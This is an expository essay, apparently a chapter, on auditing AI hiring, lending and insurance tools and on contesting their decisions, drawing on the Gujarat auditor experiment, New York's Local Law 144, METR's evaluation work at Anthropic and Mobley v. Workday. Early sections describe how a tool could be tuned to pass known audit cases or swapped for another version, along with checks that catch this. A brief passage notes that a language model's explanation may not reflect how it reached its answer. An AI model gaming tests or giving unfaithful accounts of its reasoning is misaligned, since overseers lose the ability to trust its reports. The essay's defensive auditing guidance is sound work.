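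Some operators will refuse even this. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data among the obstacles auditors frequently meet. When access is refused, the auditor should state in the report what they asked for and what the operator withheld. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "no bias found" is based on 200 questions to a chatbot or on a week with the records, which would be much stronger evidence.

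### Checking that the audited tool is the one in use

According to Cen and Alur, one advantage of output tests is that the results are sure to match how the tool behaves in practice. That is true only if the operator connects the auditor to the tool its customers use.

The two can differ for innocent reasons. A vendor may demonstrate last month's model, or the loan website's test server may lack the line about Birch because nobody copied it over. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions before release, and a developer may keep training a model after such a test. The difference can also be deliberate. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The same checks catch accidents and deception, so the auditor doesn't have to work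 out the motive first.

The most direct check is to send test cases unannounced through the public product. For the loan chatbot, the auditor asks the same questions through the audit connection and the public page, using new accounts and spreading the questions over several days. If the chatbot recommends Birch in 30% of answers on the audit connection and 45% on the public page, about 160 questions by each route would probably reveal the difference. Detecting a five-point gap would take nearly 1,400 by each route.

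Invented job applications and medical claims need more care, because a fake applicant could take a real one's interview and a fake claim could amount to fraud. The auditor should get written permission from someone senior who does not run the tool, and withdraw each application or claim before it affects anybody.

The auditor can also rerun past decisions, a check the operator can't easily prepare for. The auditor picks 500 cases at random, runs the recorded inputs through the audited version, and compares the results with the tool's original ones. An ordinary scoring model should reproduce every score exactly, but a language model won't, so the auditor first runs the cases twice to see how often the audited version's own results differ. If the two runs differ in 4% of cases but the new results differ from the originals in 11%, customers were probably getting a different model, prompt or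 set of documents. The auditor should also compare a sample of the logged results with letters or payments, since the operator could have edited the log.

The sample does not have to be huge. If another version made 1% of the decisions, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would notice it only if the two versions gave different results for that case.

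Later readers can make little use of either check unless the audit report identifies the version tested. The report should give the model file's fingerprint or, for an online service, the developer's exact version name, along with the cut-offs, the dates and the system prompt. If the prompt is secret, the report can print its fingerprint instead. An operator that stores the same details with every decision can later show whether the audited version made a particular decision.

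An annual audit can be out of date within a day. xAI, for example, edited Grok's prompt repeatedly in a single week. Operators won't pay for a full audit after every edit, but they can automatically rerun a fixed set of a few hundred cases after each change, and call the auditor back if the results change by more than an agreed amount or the developer replaces the model. The auditor should keep some of the cases secret and replace them regularly, so that nobody can tune the tool to pass them.

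### An experiment with pollution auditors

An auditor with complete access may still prefer to find nothing, because a disappointed client can hire another auditor next year. The usual remedies, professional standards and rules against owning shares in the client, do not remove the main conflict of interest, which is that the client chooses the auditor. Neither does a settlement like Practice Fusion's, under which the company itself hires its overseer.

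*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of removing that conflict. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a firm that they choose and pay. As safeguards, the regulator already recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

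These rules did not produce honest reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

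- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

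Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, the plants' own auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59%. Just below the limit were 73% of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings under the old system and roughly 5% under the new one.

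Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the client was not paying. This suggests that the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Plants also cut their pollution under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment can't show which part mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. An auditor might accept higher pay and still invent the readings if nobody checks them. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks.

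### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to other industries. But the incentive is the same whenever an employer or vendor hires its own auditor, and the Gujarat study shows that certification and rotation may do little to counter it.

Re-checking an AI audit would be harder than re-checking a pollution reading in one respect. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard instrument, whereas two honest AI auditors could choose different groups or measures of fairness and reach opposite conclusions. Re-checks therefore work only if the rules fix those choices beforehand. Repeating the measurement itself would be easier, because a second auditor can rerun a stored model on stored records and should get nearly the same numbers, while smoke changes from day to day. Re-checking a fifth of the work would also be a serious deterrent, since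 an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

Gujarat also had a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits, so owners had reason to fear an honest report. An accurate audit of an AI tool would give the operator much less reason to change the tool if no authority read it.

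A company can copy some of the design even without a regulator to assign auditors. Its board, not the team that built the tool, can choose the auditor, agree a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and sign a contract for several years so that nobody can drop the auditor over a bad report. The board can also pay a second firm to repeat a random fifth of the tests. A company that wants a flattering report won't do any of this voluntarily, which is the main argument for making audits mandatory.

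### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no pass mark. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat.

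*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and two employers using identical software can decide differently. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or has no such tool.

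Publishing is also risky, because a poor result could help someone sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with bad results may prefer to risk the fine, so the published audits probably show better results than the tools in general use would.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting the audit reports that employers and vendors had posted by November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, with reports for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

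Many of the reports would not help an applicant judge a particular employer. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers and jobs, which can hide bias. An employer can also rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In at least one of these, a program generated the scores at random, so the results were unrelated to how the tool treats applicants.

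Missing data was a wider problem, since 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

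One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published report in which it had failed a tool. The tools may all have deserved to pass, but client-paid auditing would produce the same pattern, and no one has retested these tools as the colleges re-measured the smoke.

The reports were also hard to follow from one year to the next. Some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether a change in the results came from a change in the tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency keep every audit in one public place, with a version number for the tool and the dates of the data.

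Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

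Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with the law firm's. Some of the potential violations they list concern the auditors' independence.

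The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to study why so few people complain. Part of the reason is that rejected applicants may not know that a tool scored them, or whether the law covers it. New York City's *Local Law 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

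New York's experience is therefore poor evidence against mandatory audits in general. The city left out the parts of the Gujarat design that removed the client's control over the auditor, and it rarely checked whether employers obeyed even its weaker rules.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, much deeper, employee-like access, though no law required it to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

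Redactions have already limited what an auditor could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

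SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a month before the announcement, that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and dependent on permission that the company can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Friendships don't prove that a report is biased, and METR was open about them. The point about permission is harder to answer, because METR lacks the legal powers of a government bank examiner, which the bank can't revoke.

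METR's work at Anthropic concerns the risks of developing the most advanced models, not bias in a tool that a business has deployed. Even if METR found nothing wrong with a Claude model, a borrower could not infer that a loan website using it gives fair advice, because METR would not have examined the website's system prompt or its commission from Birch. The contract for auditing the website could still use some of the same terms, letting the auditor publish without approval, limiting redactions to named kinds of secret, and allowing the auditor to state what kind of evidence the operator removed and whether the conclusions depend on it. The contract should also limit how long the operator can delay publication, perhaps to 30 days, because a warning is much less useful once the operator has replaced the model.

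## Contesting a decision made with an AI tool

To contest a decision, a person has to find out that an AI tool was involved, get the reasons and the data, find comparable cases, and obtain a review that can change the outcome. A rejected applicant usually starts with only a short email, whereas an auditor with a contract can start with the operator's logs.

### Finding out that a tool was used

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using hiring software from Workday, a US vendor, and was rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. According to HR Dive, he inferred from rejections like that one that software was making the decisions. He sued Workday in 2023.

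The guess was reasonable, but timing is weak evidence, because an ordinary web form can also reject someone at 1 a.m. for ticking "no" beside "driving licence". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises court filings in which Workday says the plaintiffs' sworn statements describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed AI features and from nearly 500 that had not. If Workday's count is right, about four-fifths of those employers were not using the features.

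Some laws, including New York City's Local Law 144, require notice that a tool is in use. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, from October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to disclose a tool's name, its purpose and the kinds of data it uses. Elsewhere, an applicant can write to the employer to ask whether software scored, ranked or screened her application, which product did so and what result it gave. She can also ask the employer to keep the records.

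A job applicant usually has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a federal employment discrimination complaint, and that time can run out before she learns that a tool scored her. Some experts think so few applicants have sued partly because they don't know these tools were used, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

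### Getting the reasons

US lenders must tell a rejected borrower the specific main reasons for the decision, even if they used a complex model to make it. Job applicants have no such general federal right. EU data-protection law gives people a broader right to an explanation of fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made that right harder to evade.

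In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, SCHUFA could deny having made any decision, and the bank could say that it did not know how the score worked.

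How strongly a lender relies on a score is a question of fact. An auditor can help answer it by testing whether staff correct the tool or merely follow it. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, reviewers largely followed the tool.

The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025 deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula isn't enough. A company might instead explain how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have been accepted with two fewer late payments. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information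 to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the tool. The right covers significant decisions based on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, and health insurance, even if a person made the final decision. The organisation must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

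Article 86 applies from the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed the rules defining and regulating these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Between those dates, an applicant could argue that she already has the right, but the employer could reply that no hiring tool is legally high-risk yet. She would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone during that period.

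### Whether an explanation would reveal who profits

An explanation of one decision will rarely expose a conflict of interest. Suppose the borrower on the loan website gets a full explanation of why the chatbot recommended Birch. She learns that it would have sent her to Alder if she had not needed the money by Friday. That may be true, but the explanation leaves out that Birch pays the site $300 per loan and Alder pays $100.

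This kind of explanation changes only the borrower's details, so it can't show her the effect of the commissions, which only the website can change. Article 86 might require the site to mention a commission that appears directly in its ranking formula, but it is less likely to cover one that influenced the developer's choice of training target two years earlier. The site could also argue that it made no decision about her, since she was free to choose Alder.

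A language model's explanation may also not reflect how the model reached its answer. But even an accurate and complete medical reason for a WISeR denial would leave out the reviewing company's fee, which is in the contract and not in the patient's file. People who suspect a conflict of interest should therefore ask separately who earns more if the request is denied.

The stated reason is still worth having. If a denial letter says that a patient never tried physiotherapy and she has receipts showing that she did, she can contest the denial without proving anything about the company's motives.

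### Getting the data

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, are trying to obtain the data through the law on credit reports. Eightfold sells software that rates job applicants. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs say the company compiled personal data about them without the required disclosures or consent, and labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before any human read their applications. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law What Employers Must Know* describes the allegation that Eightfold scraped data on more than a billion workers.

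The plaintiffs argue that these profiles are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that also covers background checks on job applicants. If they are right, an employer would have to show an applicant the report before rejecting her because of it. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the employer must then wait a reasonable time before rejecting her, and send a second notice if it does. She could use the waiting period to dispute an error.

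The plaintiffs would not have to prove bias, according to the National Law Review. The law provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one violation for each of 10,000 applicants would total $1 million to $10 million.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says that its platform uses data that candidates shared intentionally or that its customers provided. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software for employers' internal use and so is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The source of the data could matter a great deal, because a program that adds information from elsewhere is more like a background check than one that only compares a CV with a job advertisement. The issue was still open in October (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

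If the applicants won, they would get only their own profiles. They could correct a wrong job title, but without other people's profiles they couldn't tell whether the tool scored older people lower.

Mobley and his co-plaintiffs asked for other people's data, and a magistrate judge refused most of the request in May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes two obstacles. Workday's bias-testing data was confidential legal material because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also did not control its customers' applicant data in the legal sense, although its contracts let it hand the data over under a court order. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

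Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously, but the court held that mentioning the tests did not oblige it to reveal them. Such claims deserve little weight without the results. A company that commissions an audit through its lawyers may be able to keep a bad result private in the same way, so it helps to know who commissioned a published audit and whether there were others. The plaintiffs did win access to the workforce reports Workday files with the government, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

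### Two secret scores, two outcomes

American courts have disagreed about whether a public body may use a score that the affected person cannot check. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included his COMPAS risk scores. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted the answers used to calculate them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but said that future reports must warn judges about this secrecy and about studies questioning the scores' treatment of minority offenders.

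In Houston, the school district used secret software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The teachers' union sued. In 2017, a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The district settled and agreed not to end a teacher's employment based on scores the teacher could not verify.

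The score mattered less in the Wisconsin case than in Houston. The Wisconsin court accepted that the sentencing judge had other reasons and would have imposed the same sentence anyway, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job because of the score. The courts also differed on what counts as checking a score. Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records that went into his score, and the Wisconsin court thought this was enough. The Houston teachers couldn't recalculate their scores because they lacked the software and the other teachers' data. The district was also reluctant to correct one score because that could change everyone else's.

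The Houston judge's view of checking is more convincing, because Loomis could confirm that his file gave the right age but not whether the formula gave age too much weight. Still, the Houston ruling came before trial and the case then settled, so it is a weaker precedent than a state supreme court's final decision. Neither court made the vendor publish its formula. The Houston judge reasoned that the district could protect the vendor's secret by not using the scores to dismiss people.

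Both cases relied on the constitutional right to fair procedure, which binds public bodies. An applicant rejected by a private employer can't use that argument and usually has to show discrimination.

### Why bias can be certain for a group and unlikely for each member

Suppose 1,000 people from one group apply for jobs. A fair tool would reject 500 of them, but a biased one rejects 600. If the bias only adds rejections, it caused 100 of the 600, or one in six. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that their claim is more likely true than not. A rejected applicant who has only these figures can show just a 17% chance that the bias caused their rejection. If each of the 600 sued alone with this evidence, all of them would lose, including the 100 whom the tool wrongly rejected.

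If a fair tool would reject people at rate *f* and the biased tool rejects them at rate *b*, the share of rejections caused by bias is (*b* − *f*) / *b*. This share exceeds one half only if the biased tool rejects people more than twice as often as a fair one would. Courts have faced the same problem in lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where some courts ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk of disease.

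| Invented example | Fair tool rejects | Biased tool rejects | Share of rejections due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 50% | 60% | 17% |
| Very selective job | 90% | 99% | 9% |
| Insurance claim | 5% | 12% | 58% |

In the selective job, bias cuts the group's chance of being accepted from 10% to 1%, yet a fair tool would probably have turned down each rejected person anyway. When a fair tool would reject at least half the applicants, no amount of bias can push the share of rejected applicants it would have accepted above 50%. The "more likely than not" standard therefore works especially badly for hiring, where most applicants are rejected. It works better for insurance claims, most of which a fair tool would approve.

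The calculation depends on the assumption that bias only adds rejections. But a biased tool might also pass some people whom a fair one would reject. In the first example, it could then have wrongly rejected anywhere from 100 to 500 of the 600, and the rejection rates alone can't narrow that range.

Evidence about an individual can show whether a tool's bias changed the decision about her. Suppose the cut-off is 60 points and the tool deducts five points from everyone in her group. Without the deduction, someone who scored 57 would have passed, but someone who scored 40 would still have failed. An applicant who knows her score and the size of the deduction can work out whether it changed her result, but measuring the deduction requires many other people's results.

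A court can also treat being made to compete on unequal terms as an injury in itself, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025). People who want the court to stop the practice then don't need to show that they were qualified or would have got the job. Those questions still matter for monetary compensation, which the court could consider person by person at a later stage.

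A court could also divide the money. If a wrongful rejection costs someone $6,000, the tool in the first example caused $600,000 of harm, and the court could award each of the 600 people $1,000. The company would pay for exactly the harm it caused, but 500 people would receive money for a loss they never suffered, and the other 100 would get a sixth of what they lost. American courts have sometimes divided lost wages this way when an employer unlawfully passed over more people than it had jobs.

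### Where *Mobley v. Workday* stands

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far concern whether applicants can sue a vendor, which laws they can sue under, and whether they can sue as a group or only individually.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. US discrimination law covers employers' agents, and the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday. In her 2025 order, Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age. The spreadsheet software's maker would not be liable, because the software would only be carrying out the employer's rule.

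That order, issued on May 16, 2025, let people aged 40 or over join the age-discrimination claim. It covers people who have applied for jobs since September 24, 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. Workday objected that the group might contain hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. More than 15,000 have joined.

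On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, including claims by people who live and apply elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman and colleagues explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor answers for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. Lin also allowed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that such tools can screen people out for signs of illness, like medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants without ruling on its merits, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

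Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its customers control their hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". This response does not fully answer the disability claim, because a gap in work history can look like a weak qualification and also be a sign of illness.

The age claim could also fail on appeal. Workday argued that this part of the federal age-discrimination law protects employees but not applicants. Lin disagreed early in 2026, HR Dive reported, but two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have taken Workday's view. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. The company could still appeal after the trial.

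On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and deny the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. If she breaks up the group, its members would have to sue individually, and most would face the one-in-six problem with little money at stake. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

Workday argues that nothing unites these applicants. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says two companies built the three disputed features with different training data, and each employer decides whether and how to use them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

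These are one side's arguments, but the missing age analysis is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. In 2025, Lin needed only plausible allegations and said that applicants' graduation years could probably stand in for their ages. She will now examine the evidence more strictly. In *Heath v. Google LLC* (2018), a court in California refused to break up a group of older applicants, but they had all applied to one employer and claimed intentional discrimination.

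Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same outcomes from employers with and without the disputed features. People who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, so their statements can't show whether rejection rates differed. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. If the gap between the two age groups widened at many of these employers and stayed the same at those that never used the feature, the software would be the likely cause.

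That test should also report results for each employer separately. Lin said in 2025 that a group claim can survive even if a shared tool has no discriminatory effect at some employers. But pooled results can hide bias in particular jobs, as they did with pymetrics' hiring games. If Workday's tools behave similarly, the plaintiffs might do better with smaller groups, each covering one feature and similar jobs.

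### The federal retreat from evidence about outcomes

Most of these claims rely on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it excludes one group more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended it to. The doctrine suits AI tools because a developer may not know what its model has learned.

The US government has turned against the disparate impact doctrine. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on algorithms, which it later deleted. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department argued in a memo that the EEOC's guidelines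 on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

According to Mills, the attorneys general of 14 states replied on September 17 that the doctrine is lawful, constitutional and enforceable under their own laws, whatever the federal government does.

Critics of disparate impact have long argued that it pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep selection rates even across groups, which the law also forbids. The conflict is real, particularly for an employer that sets a different cut-off for each group. But Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a Justice Department memo cannot repeal a statute or bind a court. Its main effect is that applicants can expect little help from federal investigators, who have the power to demand the records that Mobley's lawyers could not get.

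State law may matter more as a result. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by saying they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing but does not have to. An employer that wants credit for its tests would presumably have to show the results, so it has a reason not to keep them confidential through its lawyers.

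### Obtaining a review that can change the outcome

The last step often fails because the review comes too late or covers too little. A rejected job applicant may win a complaint months after someone else has started work. In WISeR, a formal appeal has to wait until the patient has had the procedure. Some reviewers cannot overrule the tool, or check only whether the data were correct, which would fix a wrong date of birth but not a formula that penalises age.

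A person contesting a decision should ask for a review by someone who can reverse it and has not yet seen the tool's score, and should ask for the reviewer's reasons in writing. If those reasons only repeat the tool's, they are useful evidence to a court or regulator that nobody reconsidered the case.

A group claim can lead to a more effective review. Once an audit or lawsuit has identified the bias, the operator can correct the tool and rerun the stored applications. In the earlier example, this would identify by name roughly 100 of the 600 rejected people, and the employer could invite them to apply again or compensate them. This is possible only if the employer has kept the applications and both sides agree on how to correct the tool.
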